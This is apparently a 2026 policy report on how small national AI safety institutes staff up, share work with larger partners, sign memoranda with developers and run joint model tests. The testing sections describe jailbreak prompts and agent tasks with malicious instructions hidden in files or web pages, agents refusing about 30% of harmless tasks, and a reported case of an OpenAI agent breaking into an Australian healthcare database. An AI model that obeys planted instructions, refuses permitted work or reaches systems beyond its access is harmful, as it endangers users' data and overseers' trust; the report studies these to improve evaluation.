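The 8.8 billion yen supplement would cover even the higher sum for about four years. Experts who can lead tests of frontier models would probably cost more than either estimate, but only some of the institute's staff need that expertise. Recruiting them is the harder problem, because specialists will not easily leave secure jobs for posts that depend on one-off funding.

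Koskinen also counts about 60 AI safety researchers in Japan who work with almost no funding, and knows about a dozen people who came from abroad and left the field when they could not get any. This suggests that the institute could find recruits, although many of them may not have run large evaluations. He says it would have trouble using them well because some of its leaders keep their jobs at large technology companies, many of its staff came through ordinary government channels and have little interest in AI safety, and capable recruits have run into bureaucracy. He is not neutral, since he wants the institute to fund groups like his own. But the institute's description of its own slow, many-layered governance supports part of his complaint, and doubling the staff will not fix that problem.

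Computing is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. When an institute tests a closed model, most of the computing usually runs on the developer's machines. At an illustrative $5 per attempt, running 200 tasks ten times each would cost $10,000. Long agent tasks cost more, and an institute needs its own hardware to run large open-weight models or study a model's inner workings. Japan could share machines with its national laboratories for this, though the Liberal Democratic Party considers the country's research computing weak compared with that of other major countries.

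The most serious objection is that Japan could hire 100 people and still get no access to models before release. Even the UK institute cannot compel companies to give it that access, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri write has been under threat. Supporters can reply that access and skill reinforce each other, since a developer gains nothing from giving an early model to people who cannot find its faults. Japan could also make testing by its institute a condition of selling to the government, which might persuade companies that would ignore a voluntary request.

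The party's own solution is for developers to commission the tests, but a company that commissions a test can usually choose the scope and timing, and can go elsewhere if it dislikes the result. This is hard to reconcile with the Cabinet Office's description of the institute as a neutral public third party. To stay independent, the institute would need contracts that let it choose its own tests and report its findings to the government, and some developers might refuse those terms.

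Even if developers did not regularly provide new models to test, a team of 20 testers could examine released products in Japanese, run open-weight models, and help with inquiries under Article 16. That is enough work to justify hiring them. It is a much weaker argument for a staff of 200, which would make sense mainly if developers did provide new models regularly.

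## The case for relying on larger partners and shared work

If developers show new models to only one or two institutes before release, other countries gain little by hiring people to repeat those institutes' tests. Supporters of shared work would have each small institute cover one or two subjects it knows well and get the rest from the UK institute or from a common body that several governments fund jointly.

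Suppose ten institutes have ten testers each, and a new model needs checking in ten areas, from hacking to biological weapons. If every institute covers every area, each has one person per area, and ten people working separately each write a less thorough version of the same test. If each institute takes one area, ten people work on it together, for the same total payroll. Some areas also need specialists, such as virologists, and ten small institutes can't all expect to hire one.

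This would also be easier for developers. In 2024 CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued that making companies prove a product safe by ten different measures for ten governments is inefficient and often too expensive. The paper, which Microsoft helped fund, was about regulation and trade, but early access raises much the same problem. A company that gave ten institutes early access would have to negotiate ten contracts and deal with ten teams wanting to talk to its engineers at the same time.

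Countries that rely on a single shared test also share its mistakes. If the one institute that checks a model has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault, every country relying on it has that same chance of missing it. A second team with the same failure rate, working independently, would cut the chance to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The gain is smaller if both teams use the same software and follow the same guide, because they will miss some of the same faults. Even so, it makes sense for two institutes to check a model's most dangerous abilities, and much less sense for ten to do it.

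### Proposals for dividing the work

The recommendations CSIS wrote just before the international network first met in November 2024 are more cautious than the argument above. CSIS thought it premature to assign roles to institutes that were mostly a few months old, and advised the network to finish a few specific projects first. Later, members could divide the work according to expertise, staff and money. The American, British and Singaporean institutes would do more of it, and newer members such as Kenya and Australia would contribute in more specialised ways. But CSIS warned that putting each member in charge of a different project could slow the network, weaken its focus, and push some institutes to contribute before they were ready.

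It also called for members who contribute more to have more say in the network. That is fair to those members and gives them a reason to keep contributing, but the institutes most dependent on shared tests would have the least control over what those tests cover.

CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think tank brief, expected Britain to remain the network's leader because it had started early, had secure funding and had hired well. Some developers told CFG that they chose to work with the UK institute because its work was the best, not because it came first. This evidence is anecdotal, but if it is typical, a new institute with ten testers will struggle to attract developers' attention, and relying on Britain looks more sensible.

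CFG suggested that the EU AI Office might concentrate on enforcement and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body, a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory that European governments fund together. The office has to both enforce the AI Act and serve as the EU's safety institute, and more than 104 days after its launch it still had no head for its safety unit. A shared laboratory would suit France and Germany, which have assembled their institutes from staff at existing bodies, though they would still have to agree on who pays and who gets the results first.

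Araujo and colleagues listed research, standards and cooperation as the three core functions of the first institutes. They did not propose a division of labour, but they expected Japan to adopt British and American tests, which would be a simple form of one. They also reported a criticism that institutes may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, a problem that sharing work among institutes would not fix.

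In practice the network has divided leadership more than work. Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led its first joint testing exercise, in which several institutes ran the same evaluation and compared methods and results. Australia and Canada led the research on synthetic content. But leading a subject does not mean covering it for everyone else, and South Korea and Japan have their own plans for work on deepfakes. Some of this work may be complementary, but four countries have done or planned work on one of the less secret and less dangerous subjects, where specialisation should have been easiest.

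Cooperation also takes up staff time. CSIS noted that the G7, the UN, the OECD and the international standards bodies all draw on the same small group of officials who understand AI. If one of an institute's ten testers spends half the week on international meetings and drafts, the institute loses 5% of its testing capacity, not counting any benefits from the cooperation.

### Agreements between governments

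Much of the cooperation between individual institutes is based on memoranda, which are normally non-binding agreements. The United States and Britain signed one in April 2024. By that autumn Britain also had partnerships with Canada and France, and the US institute had begun a dialogue with the EU AI Office about developing evaluation tools together.

The partnership between Britain and Canada is a good example of a small institute working with a large one. The two governments announced it in May 2024 and renewed it in London on 13 October 2026. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the partnership combines Canada's strengths in AI research with Britain's expertise in testing. The governments have agreed to exchange information regularly on what frontier models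 can do, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on compatible security standards and improve how they share information. Sensitive reports can go through Five Eyes channels, which connect the intelligence services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

More than two years after the first agreement, the two governments still promise only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These would probably help Canada's institute the most. A Canadian tester who spent six months in London would be much better able to judge a British report, and a coordinated evaluation could let Ottawa choose some of the questions.

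Canada has partners besides Britain and Australia. In December 2025 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, hosted the first meeting of a digital partnership council with the European Commission, where the two sides agreed to deepen their work on AI, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025). The United States signed technology memoranda with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 that provide for their institutes to work with the US centre, mainly on measurement and standards. Japan and South Korea may have to rebuild some of their contacts at the US centre after the turnover there.

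### What can pass between institutes

Institutes can easily share methods and code. Britain and Singapore offer their testing software to anyone, and the network publishes its guides. Test questions are harder to share because they lose their value if they leak. An institute may give a partner its software and general method but keep its best questions private, so the partner has to write its own.

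Larger institutes can sometimes share their findings with smaller partners. The UK institute could tell Canada that a released model's safeguards failed after two days of attacks, without explaining how the attacks worked. That would be enough for Canada to warn its banks or power companies. Findings about an unreleased model are more sensitive because they can reveal to competitors and investors that the model exists and what it can do. Whether the institute may share them depends on its agreement with the developer.

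Full test reports, transcripts and details of safeguards belong to a third category, because a developer gives them to a particular institute in confidence. If that institute shared them without the developer's consent, it could expect to receive less next time. Governments may also face legal barriers. CSIS gave sensitive information about models as an example of an area where institutes might not be allowed to cooperate fully.

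The 2026 agreement between Britain and Canada does not resolve this. The published statement refers to "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" but contains no rule on whether a developer's files may be sent through those channels, who in Canada could read the files, or whether Canada could act on them. Having a secure channel does not give the sender permission to share the files. Canada's government also funds much of its safety research through universities, where academics without a security clearance would probably be unable to read them.

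These channels would also leave out most of the network. Of its ten members, only the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes. Japan, Korea, Singapore and France would need separate arrangements with Britain for sensitive material, so if every member relied on the UK institute, it could give Australia a detailed warning but Japan only a vague one.

A practical remedy is to get developers' consent in advance. The UK institute could ask each developer to sign an agreement that names the partner institutes and the kinds of material they may receive, perhaps a short finding in every case and the full report only in an emergency. Developers would have reason to resist, since each additional reader could leak the material, but they might prefer this to negotiating separately with every government on the list. Staff exchanges could also help. A Canadian working in London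 under British rules might see material that could not be sent to Canada, and would return with better judgement.

### Talks on a common body

A common body could avoid some of these transfers, because the developer would give its material to one organisation working for all the members. Canada began promoting such a body in September 2026. Prime Minister Mark Carney said a global "technology stability" organisation along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Solomon discussed the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September, after speaking to other G20 countries the Friday before. He said the body would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

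Carney's model and Solomon's description do not fit together well. The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators to coordinate financial rules. It does not inspect banks itself, and it relies on national authorities to carry out what its members agree. An AI board built the same way would still need national institutes with capable testers, so it would not save a small country much work. A board that tested models itself would, but it would need laboratories, secure computers, specialists and agreements with developers, and it would take far longer to set up.

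In a statement at the UN General Assembly on the day of the G7 talks, Canada and 19 other countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models pass certain levels of ability (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). President Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without Washington's support, a common body would rely on American developers' voluntary cooperation, as most national institutes already do.

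When reporters asked Solomon the next day whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and a C$150 million investment in AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on building a safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). The investment is three times what Canada's institute received for its first five years, and it pays for building a system rather than testing other people's.

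On 9 November, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined ten companies in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The text accepts that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when they go wrong. Nichols (2026) noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. The French safety group CeSIA also said the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

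For small institutes, the commitment to independent testing matters most, but "some" testing could mean testing by a contractor the company chooses. Britain was not among the first signatories either. The Paris call did not create the board that Canada wanted. On 18 November Carney was still warning that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon told reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

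Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) makes a related case for pooling the development of advanced models, arguing that countries without their own will have to choose between "dependence and weakness". Testing costs far less than building a frontier model, so mid-sized countries can more easily do some of it alone. But the lower cost also makes it much easier for them to agree on a common testing body.

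### What happens when a partner fails

A larger partner may have different interests. CFG saw a continuing tension between national interests and cooperation, and a government courting an AI company's investment might not want its institute to share a bad result about that company. The usual reply is that a smaller institute should rely on partners to test for widely shared risks and test for more local ones itself. Britain has as much reason as Canada to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so Canada can reasonably rely on British tests for that. Britain has much less reason to check how a model answers medical questions in Quebec French, so Canada should do that itself.

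Withholding is harder to deal with because a small institute cannot see what its partners have not shared. It can improve its position by having something they need, such as Japan's tests in Japanese or Canada's research on agents. This gives partners a reason to continue the exchange, though I would not rely on it too heavily.

 

Goodwill between institutes cannot release material that a developer has asked one of them to keep secret.

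The partner may also lose access, as the UK institute did with some early access in 2026. If ten countries rely on one institute, a single company's decision can leave all ten without a test. Defenders of shared work reply that a small institute would hardly do better alone, since a company that refuses the UK has even less reason to give Canada access. They add that a joint request from several governments that are large customers would be harder to refuse. This is a good argument for negotiating together, but it does not help much in the weeks after a company has refused. Institutes that rely on partners therefore need at least two partners and a plan for testing the public version of a model as soon as it is released.

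That plan requires some testers at home, and so does judging a partner's report. Checking a sample takes far fewer people than running the whole evaluation. Suppose the UK institute shares a large set of tasks and its results, and the results are wrong for one task in five. If a small institute picks ten tasks at random and repeats them properly, its chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. At an illustrative price of $5 per attempt, ten attempts at each of the ten tasks would cost $500, and two or three people could do the work once they had access to the model. They would be much less likely to notice that the whole set of tasks measured the wrong thing, because that takes someone who has designed tests and knows the subject.

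## The case for working through developers and outside researchers

A developer has its model, the records of how people use it, and the engineers who built it. Universities employ many of the virologists, linguists and statisticians who could help evaluate the model. An institute with ten testers can hire very few of these people, but it can get them to work together. Supporters of this approach want small institutes to sign cooperation agreements with developers, pay outside researchers to study the questions the institutes care about, and turn the results into guidance that a hospital or a bank can follow.

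### Three national models

Japan's Cabinet Office sorted national AI safety policies into three types in its April 2026 draft plan. Britain and the United States build the government's own ability to test models. The EU, with France added in brackets, relies on the AI Act and market rules. Singapore, Canada and Korea use open-source tools and the research community to get safe AI into use, an approach the plan summarises in English as "Implementable Guidance and Leveraging the Research Ecosystem". The Cabinet Office wants Japan to take the best of all three. Companies and public bodies would write the tests together, the government would be able to run them itself, and the institute would help draft rules where Japan needed them.

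Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada told its minister that Canada's AI safety institute draws on the country's AI researchers through CIFAR and the National Research Council. The institute also contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a multilingual exercise led by Singapore and Britain. A British team would be unlikely to cover those languages first.

Singapore describes itself in similar terms. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and promotes the digital industry, said AI is moving too fast for any single actor to manage alone. Still, Singapore does more than write guidance, since it also publishes its own testing software and helps lead joint tests.

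The label fits Korea least. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists evaluation and building the infrastructure for it among the institute's own tasks. Its examples of risks include models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, which is close to the British agenda. But the institute's director promised at its opening to help Korean AI companies deal with risks that hurt their competitiveness, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. Korea seems to want both a testing body and a service for its industry. France also fits its type poorly, because its institute does not enforce the AI Act.

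### What the memoranda contain

Japan, Korea, Singapore, Australia and Canada agreed at least 12 partnerships with AI developers between June 2025 and October 2026. Some are mainly about safety and others mainly about selling AI. None of the published texts, official summaries or press accounts includes a promise to hand over a model before release.

Australia published its memoranda in full. The memorandum the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic on 1 April has one clause on the country's AI safety institute. The clause provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" to build a shared understanding of new models' capabilities and risks. It does not mention access to models, test results or deadlines. Both sides describe the memorandum as a statement of intent without legal effect, and neither commits to any later arrangement. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement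 that it would share findings with Australia. It may well do so, but the memorandum does not oblige it to start or continue.

The Australian Government (2026) signed a more detailed memorandum with Microsoft on 23 April. It also has no legal effect. The two plan to exchange, among other things, methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities. Microsoft also intends to work with the institute on people who rely too much on chatbots or become emotionally dependent on them, which is a good subject for cooperation because Microsoft can observe far more conversations than a public institute could collect.

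Japan's two agreements are about methods. The Anthropic memorandum covers information and best practices on methods "for companies to evaluate" their models, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). On that wording, Japan would learn how Anthropic tests its models rather than test them itself. The OpenAI agreement is looser, with the two sides agreeing to explore opportunities, exchange views and keep talking on subjects that include cybersecurity and the needs of particular industries, according to the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026).

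Korea's agreements are somewhat more practical. The institute and OpenAI will exchange technical information to build evaluations that reflect Korean language and society, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). The agreement with Anthropic comes closest to joint testing. DigitalToday's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security* (2026) reports that the two will cooperate on safety evaluations of models and autonomous agents, including red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. Anthropic (2026) says the work involves evaluating its models in Korean and exchanging information on cyber threats, and does not mention agents. Korea and Google DeepMind have so far agreed mainly to talk. Google DeepMind (2026) promised to work with the institute "on research and best practices", and the science ministry expects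 further discussion of safety frameworks and testing methods, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"*.

The clearest evidence on early access comes from Singapore. *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* (Koh, 2026) reported that the company would hold technical exchanges with the government to evaluate Anthropic's models. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's regional policy head, said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models.

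Four months earlier, IMDA and Microsoft had agreed to write a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models, including for safety tests. They will also build evaluation tools together and study AI agents. TechNode Global reported that they may share the information they exchange with other partners "where appropriate". Britain and Canada have published less than this about passing on developers' files. Microsoft is a less useful partner for this than Anthropic or OpenAI would be. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer in the same way, though it has its own models and sells access to others through its cloud service.

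Singapore's two other agreements, both from 20 May 2026, are about using AI. The three parts of the OpenAI agreement are an applied AI laboratory, training, and wider access for citizens and businesses, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026). None is about testing. W.Media's *Google and Singapore ink MOU to deploy frontier AI at scale* (2026) describes a similar purpose for the Google agreement.

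Canada partnered with Cohere, a Toronto developer, in June 2025 to use AI in government and do research with the Canadian institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. In August the two sides signed a memorandum, which the ministry's briefing cites as an example of working with industry on safety research and testing. But the memorandum looks much more like industrial policy than a safety agreement. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* describes a non-binding plan to use AI tools across the public service and strengthen Canada's ability to export them.

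| Agreement | What it offers on safety | Access to models | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan and Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange of evaluation methods and best practices | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Japan and OpenAI, May 2026 | Exchange of views and continuing dialogue | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Korea and Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Research, and discussion of testing methods | None mentioned | Not stated |
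| Korea and OpenAI, June 2026 | Technical information for Korean-language evaluations | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Korea and Anthropic, June 2026 | Cooperation on evaluating models and agents | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Singapore and OpenAI, May 2026 | No part on testing | For training and adoption | Not stated |
| Singapore and Google, May 2026 | Mainly about using AI | For adoption | Not stated |
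| Singapore and Microsoft, June 2026 | Joint research, tools and exchange of information | A white paper on possible terms | Not stated |
| Singapore and Anthropic, October 2026 | Technical exchanges | No priority access before release | Not stated |
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges | None in the text | No |
| Australia and Microsoft, April 2026 | Technical exchanges and joint research | None in the text | No |
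| Canada and Cohere, August 2025 | Mainly about using AI in government | For adoption | No |

Agreements marked "not stated" in the table are probably non-binding too, since memoranda normally are. But the legal form does not explain the lack of access, because the US institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were also memoranda, and they set terms for receiving major new models before and after release, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). On 5 May 2026 the US centre signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow developers to provide models with some or all of their safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

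ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft also agreed to early testing by the UK institute. Microsoft signed the Australian memorandum less than two weeks before the American agreement and Singapore's about five weeks after it. So the company was willing to let governments test its unreleased models, but it offered Australia and Singapore much less. It may have doubted that smaller institutes could find anything new, or it may have had more to gain from pleasing Washington and London. Even the UK institute doesn't always get firm wording. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* provides only that cooperation "may include exploring research collaborations" with it.

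Some governments have obtained powerful models by joining developers' cyber defence programmes. In May 2026 Korea joined an OpenAI programme that gives trusted public bodies its latest models for this purpose. Japan joined too, and the United States and Canada were already members, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. A week later Reuters reported that Korea had also secured Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that find and fix software flaws. Both programmes gave the models to the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which protects networks, rather than to the safety institute. The agency can learn a lot about a model by using it, but it joined to defend Korean systems, not to check the developers' claims.

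### Grants, consortia and university hosts

Canada has gone furthest in paying outside researchers. In 2025 CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects involving more than 55 experts (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). One project at Mila, the Montreal institute, deals with the risks of companion chatbots. Another is developing a system to help civil society groups detect organised disinformation. The Vector Institute's study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models is the most relevant to a government trying to check developers.

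Canada also put C$1 million into alignment research with the UK institute in July 2025. This appears to be its share of the Alignment Project, a joint fund of about 3 billion yen ($20 million), according to Japan's Cabinet Office. If so, Canada paid less than 4% of the cost and can use all the published results.

Korea's consortium spreads the work among organisations that have their own budgets. Its 24 members agreed to cooperate on safety frameworks, technical questions and Korea's response to international rules. But some members are companies, so the consortium may have to judge its own members' products. Korea's institute could keep those companies out of decisions about test results while using their engineers to build the tools.

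Singapore's institute is part of a university, so its staff can work with academics without a grant programme. IMDA signs agreements with companies. In France, the institute's members do the research as part of their normal work, so it has less need to pay outsiders. Inria can study a model's inner workings while the national testing laboratory works on measurement. But each member has its own priorities, and someone has to persuade them to drop other work when a new model needs attention. Japan has had this problem with its national laboratories. People consulted on the Cabinet Office's plan asked for a regular forum where the partner bodies could speak frankly.

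### Speed, cost and what only a developer knows

Signing an agreement takes much less time than building a laboratory. In late May 2026, OpenAI was still considering Korea's request for a partnership with its institute, and by 16 June the two had signed. Japan does not expect its institute to reach 100 staff until March 2029. Getting results from an agreement takes longer than signing it. More than five months after Japan's institute signed with Anthropic, the Cabinet Office still listed testing new products from the institute's partners as future work.

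Outside research is also cheap, partly because universities pay most of the professors' salaries. C$200,000 might pay for one experienced tester at an institute for about a year. A grant of the same size can pay for some of the time of four or five specialists, along with their students and equipment. However, these specialists will not be on call when a new model comes out.

The best argument for this approach is that some facts are available only from the developer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese government had used its coding tool for spying. The group split its attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and people did only 10% to 20% of the work. Japan's Cabinet Office included the case in its plan. A tester with a private copy of the model could have shown that such an attack was possible, but not that someone was carrying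 it out, because the evidence was in Anthropic's customer accounts. Testers also need the developer's data to measure how often filters fail in real use.

Developers do not know everything about their own products, however. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann said in Singapore that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". He gave this as a reason to work with safety institutes, but it is also a reason for the institutes not to treat the company's account as complete.

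A small institute can use what it learns to write guidance, even without early access to models. Most companies in Japan or Singapore use models that are already on sale, and need to know what to check before they put one in a clinic or a call centre. Japan's institute has published guides on evaluation, red-teaming, data quality and responding to incidents. The Cabinet Office is also considering guidelines that AI systems themselves could read. The institute needs to keep testing its advice, because a checklist written for chatbots may miss the main risks of an agent that can send emails and move money.

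### When the developer is also a supplier

Critics object that the developer chooses what the institute sees. If a company runs five tests of a dangerous ability and presents only the three with reassuring results, the institute can examine those three closely and never learn about the other two.

The company also largely controls the timing. Sellitto said Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it "responsibly" can, which leaves the company to judge what is responsible. Singapore's Senior Minister, K. Shanmugam, had called for prompt sharing. Koh reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian healthcare database in June 2026 and that the public learned of it only in September, from the prime minister.

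Many of these companies also sell to the governments they inform. More than 1,500 officers at Singapore's government technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The country's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, so a damaging report from Singapore's institute could reduce the value of the state's investment. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million (about US$230 million) to its partnership with Singapore, roughly 30 times the annual budget usually cited for the country's safety institute. Australia's memorandum with Microsoft covers data centres and the government's purchasing arrangement as well as safety. Canada buys from Cohere, does research with it and, according to the Government of Canada (2025), has invested in it.

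An official who wants a company to open a laboratory may not welcome a colleague's report that the company's filters fail in Malay, though none of this proves that an institute has softened a finding. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised a related question about what the companies stand to gain when they warn of AI's dangers and help shape the rules.

Defenders of cooperation reply that even an institute with a large testing team depends on developers' goodwill, so avoiding agreements would not make it independent. A government that buys AI could also require test access in the purchase contract, which would bind the company in a way that a memorandum does not. Australia's texts leave room for this, since they give the companies no preference in procurement and allow separate arrangements. An institute with several partners can also ask them all the same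 question and learn something useful about any that declines to answer, for example if three developers report how often their filters fail and the fourth does not.

Outside researchers provide another check because they can study released models without relying on the developer to choose the evidence. But they need to be careful about who pays for their access. Anthropic is giving Claude access to up to 60 Korean academics for work that includes safety and model evaluation. The offer is generous, but some of them may hesitate to publish a harsh result if they could lose their accounts. The Korean government could avoid this problem by paying for the accounts. If access cost $5,000 per researcher each year, for example, the total for 60 researchers would be $300,000 a year.

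Institutes could also ask for better terms. A useful memorandum would require the developer to list every test it ran for a given danger, including those with bad results, and to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. It would also let the institute give ministers its conclusions without the company's approval. Developers might refuse some of this, but those that joined the Paris call (including Cohere, as Nichols reported) have already promised to allow some independent testing. France or Canada could ask each company to write that promise into an agreement with the national institute that states which model version testers will get and for how long.

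## Can a few dozen people check a developer's claims?

The case for full testing teams depends on whether 20 or 30 testers could catch a developer's mistakes. Published tests show that several small institutes can competently test publicly available models, but none of these tests checked a confidential claim about a new frontier model.

### The pilot of November 2024

The international network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) recorded what each of the ten members did in them and found no later network exercise as of October 2026.

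In the pilot, the United States, Britain and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore measured the model's score at 89.9%, then 96.2% after debugging, according to NIST. Britain measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

A fault in the set-up had apparently lowered the model's score by 6.3 points on a test with clear right answers. If Singapore had worked alone, it might have attributed the low score to the model. Even after the correction, the British and American scores were 1.6 points apart, more than their stated margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points combined. The institutes then discussed writing down their methods before testing and agreeing on how to report negative results.

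### Ten languages, February 2025

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, and whether an AI model can grade the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts.

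Singapore ran all the tests on its Moonshot software. Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a slightly different computing set-up changed the results. Native speakers at the participating institutes then graded the answers. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models usually did a little worse in other languages than in English, with gaps of no more than about 10 to 15 points. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

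Translation caused problems from the start. Machine translation into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin, so Canada's team needed a native speaker to edit it heavily. Another prompt was supposed to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadians graded answers under Canadian law, and the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for infringement, a mistake that a foreign institute would easily miss.

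The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often passed answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model urged caution but explained what the test would need. The AI grader passed this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader failed it.

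Most of the results came from a single run. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged the runs similar enough to use one for each language.

### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which act by using tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on hacking.

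For the first set, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so nothing could go wrong in the real world. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or ordinary jobs that an agent could easily do unsafely. For example, a user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password.

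The larger agent, a closed-weight model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller open-weight one passed 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use a tool. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A minister who saw only the 46% would probably assume that the larger agent behaved dangerously in all the tasks it failed.

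Translating tools was harder than translating prompts. If a translator changed a person's name in a task but not in the simulated address book, the agent could not find the person and failed for a reason unrelated to safety. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools and could not test every translated tool.

Automated grading was also less reliable than in the second exercise, although the tasks and models were different. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. If all the errors go in the same direction, a pass rate can be wrong by as much as the disagreement rate. With 25% disagreement, a true pass rate of 46% could be measured as anything from 21% to 71%. The grading models were usually too lenient, so the measured rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

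France and Korea ran their own variations. The original instructions asked the grading model to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. France wrote instructions without that step and tried them on a model running on its own machines. Korea tested one agent at 11 temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect. It also compared six open-weight models and found that larger ones were generally safer. One large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud, and Korea could not tell whether the model or the grader caused this result.

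Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open models 119 tasks from two public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect.

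On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but failed them in others, and the other model did the same on 39 tasks. A tester who tried each task once could easily report that a model lacked an ability it had.

### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

In 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes ran their own joint test, which Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The test is the best evidence so far of what small teams can do. The paper has eight authors, four from each institute, though others may have helped.

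The Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether AI agents would leak passwords or private details during ordinary work, when nobody was attacking them. They wrote 12 office tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling a refund and booking a flight. Each institute built its own testing system, Korea's with the UK institute's Inspect software and Singapore's with its own software. Both used the same three agents and the same grading model, and ran every task ten times per agent, for 720 runs in total.

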